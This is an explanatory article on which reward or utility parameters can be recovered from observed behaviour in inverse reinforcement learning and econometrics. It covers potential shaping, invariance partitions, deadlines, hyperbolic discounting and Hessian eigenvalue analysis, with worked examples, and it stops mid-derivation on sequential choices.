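# Identifiability of reward and utility parameters from observed behaviour

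## What it means to recover a utility function from behaviour

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome an agent might bring about, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent values more. Economists, psychologists and engineers use such functions to explain and predict choices. Nobody can inspect the function directly in people or animals, so an observer must infer it from a record of behaviour, such as purchases, routes, moves in a game or turns of a steering wheel. Economists call this structural estimation, and control engineers call it inverse optimal control. Machine learning researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning, and they tend to say *reward* instead of *utility* when choices come in a sequence.

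Different utility functions can lead to the same choices, or to choices so similar that no realistic amount of data would be enough to tell them apart. The study of identifiability is about which properties of a utility function can be determined from behaviour.

### The forward problem: from utility to choices

Suppose a traveller can drive to work on a toll road in 20 minutes or on a free road in 40. Each option has a list of features, φ, which here are the minutes and pounds spent. Each feature has a weight, and these weights are the utility parameters, θ. The utility of an option is the weighted sum θ·φ. If each minute lowers utility by 0.1 and each pound lowers it by 0.5, then with a £2 toll, the toll road has a utility of −3 and the free road has a utility of −4.

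Scores determine behaviour only in combination with a decision rule. A perfect maximiser would take the toll road every day, but real people's choices vary, so most models assume a softmax agent, which picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × utility). When β, the inverse temperature, is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to a perfect maximiser. With β = 1, the traveller takes the toll road on about 73 per cent of days.

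Many choices also affect what the agent can do later, and for these the standard model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, and dynamics p(s′ | s, a), which give the probability of each next state after an action. It also has a reward r(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t. A policy π(a | s) is the probability with which the agent takes each action in each state. For a softmax agent three equations determine it:

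Q(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

The value of an action, Q, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. The value of a state, V, is a smoothed maximum of the Q values available there. Q and V are defined in terms of each other, but Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the definitions have exactly one solution when the discount factor γ is below 1. The forward problem, finding the policy that a given reward produces, therefore has one answer once the dynamics, discounting and noise are fixed.

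Economists and machine-learning researchers explain the randomness in behaviour differently. Economists assume that the agent maximises exactly, but that each option carries a random bonus or penalty the observer cannot see. Machine-learning researchers assume that the agent earns something extra for keeping its policy unpredictable. Kang shows that the two explanations lead to identical equations when the noise is suitably scaled, so no record of states and actions can be used to distinguish them.

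### The inverse problem: from choices back to utility

The usual way back is maximum likelihood. The observer proposes a θ, solves the forward problem, and computes how probable the recorded choices would have been. When the dynamics are known, the part that depends on θ is the log-likelihood

ℓ(θ) = Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t; θ),

and the estimate is the θ that makes it largest. At the top, the feature totals that the model predicts equal the totals in the record; *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, gives this matching condition for the standard machine-learning method. How sharply ℓ falls away from the top in each direction, which its matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) measures, shows how firmly the data hold the estimate in place.

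Suppose the observer has watched the traveller long enough to know the 73 per cent figure exactly. The logarithm of the odds, log(0.73/0.27), is about 1, and for a softmax agent with β = 1 this equals the difference in utility between the roads. The observer therefore has one equation, in which 20 times the utility lost per minute, minus 2 times the utility lost per pound, equals 1. The true values, 0.1 and 0.5, satisfy it, but so do 0.2 and 1.5 and every other pair on the same line. Another thousand days at the same toll would not help to tell these pairs apart, but raising the toll to £4 would, because the true values then predict that the traveller takes the toll road on half of all days, while 0.2 and 1.5 predict 12 per cent.

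Parameters are identifiable when the map from θ to choice probabilities is one-to-one, meaning that no two values of θ give the same probabilities for every choice the observer could see. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the economic and machine-learning literatures, ask whether the mapping from reward, dynamics and discount factor to the policy can be inverted. It cannot be without further restrictions. Sequential choices add a difficulty that the commuting example lacks, because the log-odds reveal differences in Q, which combines an action's immediate reward with the rewards it makes available later. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, regard separating the two as the fundamental challenge of the field. The observer will also infer different payoffs from the same choices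 if their assumptions about the dynamics, the agent's options, what the agent knew, or the noise are wrong.

Parameters are structurally identifiable if unlimited data would determine them, and practically identifiable if the available data determine them to a useful precision. Cao and colleagues draw a similar distinction between estimating the agent's policy and recovering the reward from it. The policy can be estimated by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state, and the estimates converge if the agent keeps returning to every state. Recovering the reward is a separate problem because it remains even when the policy is known exactly, so more counting doesn't help.

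Proving that only one utility function of a certain type fits an agent's complete preferences does not guarantee that finite data will identify that function, though decision theorists often treat such a proof as justification for estimating it. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, point out that a sequence of utility functions can fit larger and larger finite sets of choices and still converge on the wrong function. They ensure convergence on the right one for several standard models by considering only gambles over money, where a gamble that pays more in every contingency must be better.

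Noise in an agent's choices can help identify its utility function. A perfect maximiser's choices show only which option it prefers most, while a softmax agent's choice frequencies also show how strongly it prefers one option to another. Cao and colleagues note that very little can be inferred about the reward of an agent that never errs, because a constant reward makes every action optimal and is therefore consistent with any behaviour.

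### Degeneracy, correlation and insensitivity

Recovery can fail in three ways, which call for different remedies.

- **Degeneracy** means that different parameters produce exactly the same behaviour. Someone who gives every film a mark and watches the highest would watch the same films after adding five to every mark.
- **Correlation** means that two parameters trade off against each other. If the fast trains are always the dear ones, a passenger on the slow train may be short of money or merely in no hurry.
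- **Insensitivity** means that a parameter hardly matters to the choices on record. A dislike of oysters leaves little trace in the bills of someone whose usual restaurants almost never serve them.

All three appear in a well-known study, *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987), which modelled the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, for each bus, Zurcher could keep the engine and bear running costs that rose with mileage, or pay for a replacement. Rust had ten years of monthly records on 104 buses and wanted to infer Zurcher's cost function from them, including the cost of passengers' annoyance at breakdowns, which accounts don't record.

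Observed decisions did not determine the absolute level of running costs, because subtracting the same amount from the utility of both options changes no decision. Rust therefore set the cost of running a new engine to zero by convention. The decisions did not determine the scale of the costs either, but Rust could use outside information for that, since the company's actual bill for a replacement averaged about $8,000.

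A change in the discount factor, γ, could be largely offset by a change in the slope of the cost curve. A manager who looks years ahead will replace an engine over a small rise in monthly costs, while one who cares only about this month needs a large rise. For the buses bought in 1975, Rust's estimate of the slope was about 31 times as large with γ = 0 as with γ = 0.9999. Over 4,292 monthly observations, the log-likelihoods differed by only 1.9, too little to favour either model at the usual 5 per cent level.

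Zurcher's choices were not very sensitive to the shape of the cost curve. Rust tried running costs that rise in a straight line, level off, or rise steeply at high mileage. Even with 8,156 observations, he could not reject any of these shapes when he tested them against a model with a separate free cost for each of 90 mileage bands. The bands ran to 450,000 miles, but no engine in the data passed 390,000, so costs beyond that mileage could affect the recorded decisions only through Zurcher's expectations. Rust chose the straight line and the square root partly for their simplicity and partly because of prior knowledge of the business.

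Degeneracy is a structural failure, which more data of the same kind will never fix. Correlation and insensitivity are usually practical failures that a larger or more varied record can fix, though sometimes the data needed would be impractical to collect. A small change in the data can turn a structural failure into a practical one. If the commuter's toll never changes, the two weights are degenerate. If it occasionally changes by a penny, they are identifiable in theory, but their estimates are too strongly correlated to separate in practice.

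Randomness in the model also affected how much Rust could learn. If mileage were all that mattered to Zurcher, he would replace every engine at the same mileage, and that one number could determine at most one cost parameter. Rust added factors that Zurcher saw but Rust did not, which made the replacement rate vary smoothly with mileage, and the resulting curve can determine several parameters.

### Where the question came from

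In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether someone observing an optimal controller could recover the coefficients of the quadratic cost it minimises. A quadratic cost penalises the squared deviation from a target and the squared effort spent correcting it. According to *Inverse optimal control problem in the non autonomous linear-quadratic case* (2024), Kalman treated the simplest case, with one control input and an infinite horizon.

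Economists came to the problem of recovering utility from behaviour by studying demand and labour. Daniel McFadden's 1973 work supplied the softmax formula for one-off choices, and Thomas Sargent estimated a dynamic model of firms' demand for labour in 1978. Rust's study of bus engine replacement extended McFadden's formula to sequences of decisions. It also supplied a practical method, in which an inner loop solves the forward problem and an outer loop searches for better parameters. Rust described the task as an "inverse" problem. Operations researchers had long derived the best replacement policy from assumed costs, while Rust inferred the costs from observed replacement decisions.

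In machine learning, the usual starting point is Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They wanted to understand what natural systems such as animals are optimising, and to obtain rewards for artificial agents in tasks like driving, where the right reward is hard to write down. They began by characterising every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. They found so many, including trivial ones, that they named degeneracy as a key issue for all three of their algorithms. The economic and machine-learning lines of work then developed largely separately, with different vocabularies for what Kang shows to be one probabilistic model.

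### Copying an agent, predicting it and serving it

How much identifiability matters depends on what the observer wants the utility function for. Copying an agent in familiar surroundings does not require one. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, contrasts inverse reinforcement learning with behaviour cloning, which directly learns the action the expert takes in each state.

Methods that estimate a reward can also succeed without finding the right one. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed a reward of the form θ·φ and trained a learner to match the expert's expected feature totals. Two policies with equal totals earn the same expected reward whatever θ is, so the learner does about as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, even if that reward remains unknown. The largest published application that Rawat and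 Rust know of, in Google Maps, fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. That improvement does not require the estimated parameter values to be the only ones that fit the trips.

Prediction under new conditions is more demanding. An observer can always divide the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities by β and call the result the reward. Rawat and Rust note that this trivial estimate reproduces the behaviour perfectly in the original setting. But the estimate depends on the original dynamics, so its predictions can be wrong when the dynamics change. The economist Robert Lucas made the general point in 1976 that people's decision rules change with the circumstances they respond to, so a pattern fitted to past behaviour may fail just when a policymaker relies on it. Denmark, for instance, has long taxed new cars very heavily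 and has seldom varied the tax, so past sales give little direct evidence of what a cut would do. To predict the effects, economists had to estimate what car owners value and then simulate their choices under other taxes. Some predictions of this kind are still correct when the reward is only partly identified, but that has to be checked case by case.

Anyone acting on another person's behalf faces the same difficulty. Of the two pairs of weights that fit the commuter's record at a £2 toll, the true one implies that a minute is worth 20p, and the other about 13p. Suppose a planner could build a bypass that saves this traveller ten minutes a trip for a charge of £1.60. The saving is worth £2 under the true weights, so the traveller gains, but only £1.33 under the other pair, which implies that the traveller would be better off without the road.

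## Changes to the reward that leave behaviour exactly the same

To isolate the ambiguity that no amount of data can remove, suppose an observer has seen enough of a softmax agent's behaviour to know its policy exactly. Suppose the observer also knows the dynamics, the agent's discount factor γ and its β. Without β, the observer could not separate the scale of the reward from the amount of noise in the agent's choices.

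The commuter's log-odds revealed the difference in utility between two roads. In the same way, the log-odds of two actions, a and b, in the same state reveal the difference between their action values:

(1/β) [log π(a | s) − log π(b | s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

Observed choices don't determine the overall level of the action values in that state, because adding the same number to all of them leaves every choice probability unchanged. An agent chooses only among the actions available in its current state, not between states.

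Shifting those levels does change the reward, however. The reward for an action is its Q-value minus the discounted value of the next state, so raising the values in one state lowers the implied reward of every action that leads there from another state. A change in the reward therefore leaves behaviour the same only if, for every action, it equals the shift in the current state minus the discounted shift in the next state.

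### Potential shaping

Changes that fit together in this way have a simple form. Pick any function ψ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state. Then add to the reward for each action the discounted expected potential of the next state, minus the potential of the current one:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ψ(s′) | s, a] − ψ(s)

When the agent moves to state s′, this change adds γψ(s′) to its reward. One step later, when the agent acts in s′, the change subtracts ψ(s′). Discounted by γ, the later loss equals the earlier gain, so the two cancel whatever the agent does. Only the −ψ for the starting state remains, and the agent's actions can't affect it.

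Kang proves the result for softmax agents by guessing the new action values and checking the guess. The guess is that shaping lowers every action value in a state by that state's potential, so that Q̃(s, a) = Q(s, a) − ψ(s). The value of the state then falls by the same amount, because a term common to all the actions comes out of the sum:

Ṽ(s) = (1/β) log Σ_b exp(β [Q(s, b) − ψ(s)]) = V(s) − ψ(s)

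The guess is right if it satisfies the equation that defines action values. Putting the shaped reward and Ṽ into that equation gives

r̃(s, a) + γ E[Ṽ(s′)] = r(s, a) + γ E[ψ(s′)] − ψ(s) + γ E[V(s′)] − γ E[ψ(s′)]

= r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − ψ(s)

= Q(s, a) − ψ(s).

The two terms in E[ψ(s′)] cancel, leaving the guess. Because the equations have only one solution, the guess gives the action values under the shaped reward. Shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, so the gaps between those values stay the same, and so does the policy.

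### An example with two states

An agent moves between two states, A and B. In each it can stay or switch, and both actions always succeed. It earns 1 each time it stays in B and nothing otherwise, and γ is 0.9. Now let ψ(A) = 0 and ψ(B) = 10, and add γψ(next state) − ψ(current state) to each reward. Switching from A to B then earns 0.9 × 10 = 9, staying in B earns 1 + 9 − 10 = 0, and switching from B to A earns −10.

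| Action | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original Q | Shaped Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Switch from A to B | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Switch from B to A | 0 | −10 | 8.1 | −1.9 |

The action values in the table are for an agent that acts perfectly from the next step on. Staying in B for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Switching from A reaches B one step later, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Under both rewards, switching is worth 0.9 more than staying when the agent is in A, and staying is worth 1.9 more than switching when it is in B. An agent that applies the softmax formula to these values with β = 1 therefore switches from A 71 per cent of the time and stays in B 87 per cent of the time, whichever reward it has.

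Researchers call that agent Boltzmann-rational. The softmax agent defined earlier differs slightly because it allows for its own future mistakes when it calculates each action's value. Its gaps are about 0.69 in A and 1.69 in B, again the same under both rewards, so it switches from A 67 per cent of the time and stays in B 84 per cent of the time.

The two rewards have little in common as descriptions of what the agent likes. Under the first, the agent enjoys being in B, while under the second it gets nothing from being there but enjoys the journey to B and hates the journey back.

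Without the fine for leaving B, adding the bonus of 9 for entering B to the original reward would change the agent's behaviour. A perfect maximiser starting in A would move back and forth between the two states, for a total of about 47, instead of staying in B, for a total of 18. Engineers meet this problem when they add rewards to help a system learn. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces some well-known bugs of this sort to bonuses that did not come from a potential.

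### No other reward fits

For a softmax agent in a known environment, potential shaping accounts for all of the ambiguity. Rearranging the softmax formula gives the reward in terms of the policy and the state values:

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′) | s, a]

Any other reward r̃ that produces the same policy must satisfy the same equation with its own state values, Ṽ. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the policy term, so the two rewards differ only by potential shaping with ψ = V − Ṽ.

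Cao and colleagues prove the stronger result that the policy puts no restriction on the state values. For any policy that gives every action some probability, and any function v of the state, substituting v for V in the equation gives a reward that produces that policy and has v as its value function. They prove this by considering the state where the true value exceeds v by the most. Because the agent discounts the future, that excess can be no larger than γ times itself, so it cannot be positive. The same argument rules out a shortfall. An observer who knows the policy perfectly therefore cannot tell whether the agent is better off in one state than in another. Kang traces the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who established it for discrete choice models in 2002.

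Ng and colleagues' *Policy invariance under reward transformations* had also shown that any change other than potential shaping or positive rescaling may lead a perfect maximiser to a worse policy, unless one assumes something about the environment. In a particular environment, however, many other changes can be harmless to such an agent.

Setting v to zero everywhere gives the trivial reward, (1/β) log π. Shaping changes the expected total of every policy by the same amount, so the trivial reward correctly measures how much better one policy is than another. In the example, staying in B for ever earns 10 more than moving to A and staying there, under both rewards. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) use this to estimate how an agent would fare if, for example, a platform withdrew one of its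 options. Their method needs the original dynamics and discount factor, but not the true reward.

### Counting the dimensions

With |S| states and |A| actions, an unrestricted reward has |S||A| entries. The policy supplies only |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves |S| dimensions of the reward undetermined, one for each state's value of the potential ψ. The most familiar ambiguity, adding a constant to every reward, is the case where ψ is the same in every state.

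Behaviour leaves a fraction 1/|A| of the reward's dimensions undetermined, where |A| is the number of actions. In the two-state example, it determines two dimensions out of four. With 100 states and ten actions, it determines 900 out of 1,000. The existence of reward changes that leave behaviour exactly the same therefore gives no general reason to expect that only a few dimensions of a reward are recoverable.

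When the reward has fewer parameters, behaviour may identify all of them. If the reward has the form θ·φ, a change in θ is a null direction only when its effect on the reward matches some potential shaping. An observer who already knew that the agent could be rewarded only for staying in B could recover the size of that reward exactly, because no potential shaping changes that entry without changing at least one of the other three.

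Economists usually deal with the |S| missing numbers by fixing the reward of one "anchor action" in each state, often at zero. Kang shows that the probability of the anchor action gives an equation whose only unknowns are the state values, and that the state values and the policy then give the reward. Van der Laan and colleagues allow a more general convention that fixes a weighted average of the rewards in each state.

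An observer cannot tell from the choices whether the anchor is right. In the example of A and B, assuming that switching has zero reward recovers the original reward, while assuming that staying has zero reward recovers the shaped reward, which fits the choices just as well. econirl's *Identification and Anchors*, a guide to software for estimating rewards, warns that a wrong anchor produces a reward that is consistent with the observed policy but is not the agent's own.

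### Invariance partitions

Other agents and other kinds of data have different ambiguities. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes them all in the same way, building on *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). It treats whatever the observer sees, such as a policy or a ranking of possible histories, as the output of a function f of the reward. Two rewards belong to the same group if f gives the same output for both, and the division of all possible rewards into these groups is called the invariance partition of f. With unlimited data, an observer can find out which group contains the true reward, but can't narrow it down any further.

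An invariance partition can also describe what a particular use of the reward requires. Let g be whatever the observer wants to compute, such as the best policy. Mistaking one reward for another does no harm if g gives the same output for both. The data are therefore sufficient exactly when each group of f lies inside a single group of g. By the same test, one data source is at least as informative as another when each of its groups lies inside a single group of the other. Processing the data cannot remove an ambiguity, because two rewards that give the same action values also give the same result for anything computed from those values.

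Skalse and Abate prove that the groups are the same for Boltzmann-rational agents and for the softmax agents defined earlier. Two rewards belong to the same group if and only if they differ by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution arises when the reward may depend on the next state. For example, these agents treat a ticket that pays £10 one time in ten the same as a ticket that always pays £1, because the expected reward is the same. Rewards for transitions that never happen can take any value.

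With 100 states and ten actions, a reward that depends on the next state has 100,000 entries, while the policy still supplies only 900 numbers. The 99,000 null dimensions this adds concern only how an expected reward is divided among possible next states, which makes no difference to these agents in that environment. A count of null dimensions therefore means little unless one knows how the reward was written.

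Skalse and Abate also show that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by shaping, redistribution and positive rescaling. A softmax agent's behaviour is therefore enough to rank every policy correctly, as long as the environment stays the same.

### Agents that never err

With a perfect maximiser, there is no noise to reveal how strongly it prefers one action to another, so the groups of indistinguishable rewards are much larger. Skalse and Abate characterise them as follows. Choose any function v of the state, and then any reward r̃ for which

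r̃(s, a) + γ E[v(s′) | s, a] ≤ v(s),

with equality for the actions that were best under the original reward and for no others. All such rewards have the same best actions.

In the two-state example, the reward for staying in A could be any number below 0.9, however negative, and a perfect maximiser would still go to B and stay there. But a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 would behave differently if that reward changed. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 would lower the agent's probability of switching to B from 71 to 60 per cent.

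When every state has a single best action, the conditions on the reward are all inequalities once v is free to vary. The rewards that satisfy them fill a region with as many dimensions as the reward has entries, so the behaviour limits how the entries can compare but does not fix the value of any combination of them.

The best policy also doesn't determine how the other policies rank. An agent that starts in A and always stays gets a total reward of 5 if the reward for staying in A is 0.5, and −10 if it is −1. An agent that always switches gets 0 in both cases. The best policy is the same under both rewards, but always staying ranks above always switching under the first and below it under the second. Skalse and Abate prove that such reversals are possible in every environment except one with a single state and two actions. Someone choosing among second-best policies for the agent may therefore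 choose wrongly.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Many methods assume that the reward depends on the state but not on the action, which leaves only |S| unknowns. Shaping then makes the reward ambiguous only if it turns one such reward into another. This requires the expected potential of the next state, E[ψ(s′) | s, a], to be the same for every action a in a given state s.

Cao and colleagues show that, in environments without chance, behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one move from some common state, or if a chain of such links connects them. If moves have random outcomes, the same test works as long as the actions in each state differ enough in where they lead.

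The test fails for someone who works and rests on alternate days and can choose only what to do on each. Raising the reward of every working state by 1 and lowering that of every resting state by 1/γ does not change how any two plans compare. An observer could learn from the record which tasks and which pastimes this person prefers, but not whether they would rather be at work or at rest.

States A and B are linked, since the agent can reach either from A. But a state-only reward cannot explain the behaviour in the example. Under such a reward, the agent's choice would depend only on how much better B is than A, so it would switch from A exactly as often as it stays in B. The softmax agent switches from A 67 per cent of the time and stays in B 84 per cent of the time. The data can therefore sometimes show that restricting the reward to states is wrong, which is an advantage over fixing an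 anchor.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a 2017 method, is designed to learn the reward and the potential as separate parts of one model. Kang finds that even perfect training yields only log π, which the observer could have estimated by counting choices. Separating the reward from the potential requires a state-only reward, deterministic dynamics, and states that are suitably connected and covered by the data.

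### Deadlines and unreachable states

A known deadline can remove most of the ambiguity, because no later reward offsets the shaping term on the last move. Suppose the agent in the two-state example has β = 1 and a fixed number of moves, with no reward afterwards. If it is in A on its last move, the original reward gives it no reason to prefer either action, so it switches half the time. With the shaped reward, switching still earns 9, so the agent switches almost every time.

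Cao and colleagues show that, for a softmax agent with a deadline, behaviour can determine the whole reward function up to a constant. The reward function must not change over time, and the observer must know the final reward. Otherwise, changes to the final reward, or to rewards as the deadline approaches, could offset other changes and leave behaviour the same. The agent must also be able to reach every state in some common number of moves, by routes that differ enough in how long the agent spends in each state.

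For an agent that starts in A, a deadline of two moves is enough. The last move reveals the difference between the two immediate rewards in each state, and the first move reveals how the rewards in A compare with those in B. Other environments can take longer. Cao and colleagues give an example with three states, in which A leads to B or C, C leads to B, and B leads back to A. Their general formula guarantees recovery in this example with seven moves.

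States that the agent can never reach add to the ambiguity. Each one adds |A| − 1 dimensions, because the observer never sees how the agent would choose there. If 20 of the 100 states in the earlier example were unreachable, behaviour would determine 720 dimensions of the reward instead of 900. Skalse and Abate leave such states out of the model, which is reasonable if the states will stay unreachable. A perfect maximiser can also leave reachable states unvisited by choice. If it starts in B, it never leaves, so the observer never sees it choose in A. A softmax agent eventually tries every action, so it visits every state it can reach.

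### Agents that do not discount exponentially

Potential shaping relies on an agent that discounts every step by the same factor, since only then does the reward added for reaching a state cancel the reward subtracted on leaving it, whatever date the agent evaluates them from. Experiments suggest that people come closer to hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps ahead the weight 1/(1 + kt) for some constant k. People who discount this way can change their minds just because time has passed.

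*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym membership. The rewards are −1 for buying it, −16 for exercising, 30 for enjoying the benefits and 0 for going home at any point. With k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it seems worth doing. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. A resolute agent sticks to the plan. A naive agent joins and then goes home because it did not foresee the change of mind, and a sophisticated agent foresees it and never joins.

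Skalse and Abate show that the ambiguity for softmax versions of the naive and sophisticated agents has much the same structure as before. Two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when their action values differ by a number that depends only on the state, and these numbers can be chosen freely. No simple formula gives the corresponding change in the reward, so the observer has to work it out backwards from the end of the episode, which must come within a limited number of steps. Skalse and Abate leave the exact ambiguity for resolute agents as an open problem, because what such an agent does in a state can depend on when it gets there.

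The ambiguity is a bigger problem here than with exponential discounting. A second reward gives 1 for buying the membership, −1 for exercising and 0 for enjoying the benefits. Under both this reward and the first, a naive agent values joining at 1 and exercising at −1, relative to going home. So with β = 1, it joins 73 per cent of the time in both cases and, having joined, exercises 27 per cent of the time.

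Now suppose an adviser wants to tell this person what to do if they discounted consistently, with γ = 0.9. Under the first reward, exercising is worth −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11, so the person should exercise. Under the second, it is worth −1, so they should go home. The adviser could not tell which advice is right by watching the person at the gym, however long they watched. Skalse and Abate prove that almost every environment with episodes of limited length allows such conflicts. These conflicts arise whenever the weight the agent gives to the next step, relative to the present one, differs from the adviser's γ.

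## How the Hessian of the likelihood shows which directions can be recovered

When a model has only two or three features, an observer may be able to spot which changes in the weights leave behaviour the same. But applied models often have dozens of features, and the record may include few choices that would separate their effects. The usual method is to calculate the Hessian of the log-likelihood and look for directions in which the log-likelihood is flat, because the data don't constrain the parameters in those directions.

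### Eigenvectors and eigenvalues

At the peak of the log-likelihood, the slope is zero in every direction, so a small step δ away from the peak lowers the log-likelihood by about ½ δᵀHδ. H is the Hessian of the negative log-likelihood, a matrix with one row and one column for each parameter.

An eigenvector of H is a vector v that keeps its direction when multiplied by H, so that Hv = λv for some number λ, its eigenvalue. Because H is symmetric, it has as many mutually perpendicular eigenvectors as there are parameters. A step of length x along one of them lowers the log-likelihood by about ½λx², and the drop for any other step is the sum of the drops for its components along the eigenvectors.

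Suppose H has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 3, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1. Raising both parameters by the same amount therefore worsens the fit three times as much as raising one and lowering the other by that amount. If both rows were (2, 2), the eigenvalues would be 4 and 0, and raising one parameter while lowering the other by the same amount would not worsen the fit.

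The directions that the Hessian H sends to zero make up its kernel, and the directions at right angles to the kernel make up its image. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) define the identifiable subspace as the image of the Hessian. They note that an observer cannot estimate the reward along a direction with zero curvature, however many trajectories the agent supplies.

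### One-off choices

For a softmax agent that makes separate choices from menus of options, the Hessian has a simple formula. The log-probability of choosing option i is

log p_i = β θ·φ_i − log Σ_j exp(β θ·φ_j).

Differentiating with respect to θ gives the gradient β(φ_i − φ̄), where φ̄ = Σ_j p_j φ_j is the average of the options' features, weighted by their probabilities. Differentiating again leaves only the effect of θ on φ̄, since φ_i is fixed. With the sign reversed and the choices n added up, the result is

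H = β² Σ_n Σ_j p_nj (φ_nj − φ̄_n)(φ_nj − φ̄_n)ᵀ.

Multiplying a column vector by its own transpose gives the outer product, a table of the products of all pairs of the vector's entries. The inner sum is therefore the covariance matrix of the features on one menu, and the Hessian is β² times the sum of these matrices. *Multinomial Choices and Event Counts*, a textbook chapter on models of this kind, gives the same formula with β set to 1.

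The formula contains the menus and the choice probabilities but not the choices the agent made, so for these models the Hessian and the Fisher information are the same matrix at any given θ. Before anyone answers a questionnaire, its designer can therefore calculate which weights the answers would reveal.

A covariance matrix also has no negative eigenvalues, so the log-likelihood never curves upwards. Bierlaire credits McFadden with showing in 1974 that, under weak conditions, the log-likelihood has no local peaks below the global maximum where a search for the best fit could get stuck.

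When a menu has only two options, its covariance matrix is p(1 − p) d dᵀ, where d is the difference between their features and p is the probability of choosing the first. Such a choice gives information only about the direction d. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the agent is equally likely to choose either option, and close to zero when the agent is almost certain to choose one of them. A menu of J options can give information about at most J − 1 independent directions.

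A feature that is the same for every option in a menu can affect the choice only if its weight differs between options. Hasan, Wang and Mahani (2014), in *Fast Estimation of Multinomial Logit Models*, demonstrate their software on 1,182 people who chose to fish from a beach, a pier, a boat or a charter boat. An angler's income is the same whichever they choose, so the model gives income a separate weight for each option. Adding the same amount to all four income weights doesn't change the likelihood, and neither does adding the same amount to all four constants. The full model has 13 coefficients, and these two shifts are its null directions. Hasan and colleagues remove both by measuring the income weights and the constants relative to one option, which leaves 11 coefficients to estimate.

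### A traveller with three weights

Suppose a traveller values time saved, money saved and comfort, measured in units of ten minutes, one pound and one point on a comfort scale. An observer records two choices, each between two options. In the first choice, one option is better by one unit of time and one of money, and in the second, one is better by two units of each. The options in each choice are equally comfortable, so the feature differences are (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 0).

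At θ = 0 the traveller doesn't care about any of the three and chooses at random, so p(1 − p) is ¼ for both choices. With β = 1,

H = ¼ (1, 1, 0)(1, 1, 0)ᵀ + ¼ (2, 2, 0)(2, 2, 0)ᵀ,

which has the rows (1.25, 1.25, 0), (1.25, 1.25, 0) and (0, 0, 0).

| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue | Change in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 2.5 | Time and money both rise |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | 0 | Time rises and money falls by the same amount |
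| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | Comfort rises |

Only the sum of the weights on time and money can be recovered. If the sum is 2, the two weights could be 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 5 and −3. The last pair would mean that the traveller would rather spend money than save it. The weight on comfort could be anything.

The second choice's feature differences are twice as large as the first's, so it adds four times as much curvature, but in the same direction. Recording each choice a hundred times would raise the first eigenvalue from 2.5 to 250 and leave the others at zero. Asking the traveller to give up a unit of money for a unit of time would help more, because that choice has the feature difference (1, −1, 0) and a single answer raises the second eigenvalue to 0.5. The weight on comfort cannot be recovered until the traveller chooses between options that differ in comfort.

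The example uses θ = 0 only to keep the arithmetic easy. If the true weights were 1, 1 and 0, the traveller would pick the better option 88 per cent of the time in the first choice and 98 per cent in the second. Nearly predictable choices carry less information, so the first eigenvalue would be 0.35 instead of 2.5, but the other two would still be zero.

With many options and features, the same check uses linear algebra. *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (2026) lists a set of conditions under which a softmax model's Fisher information matrix has no zero eigenvalues. One condition is that no feature in the data is an exact linear combination of the others. The traveller's record breaks it, because time and money always differ by equal amounts.

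### Sequential choices

In a Markov decision process, let Q_φ(s, a) be the discounted total of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Let V_φ(s) be the average of Q_φ(s, a) over the actions, weighted by the policy. Differentiating the softmax agent's value equations with respect to θ gives

∇Q(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ E[∇V(s′) | s, a]

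∇V(s) = Σ_b π(b | s) ∇Q(s, b).

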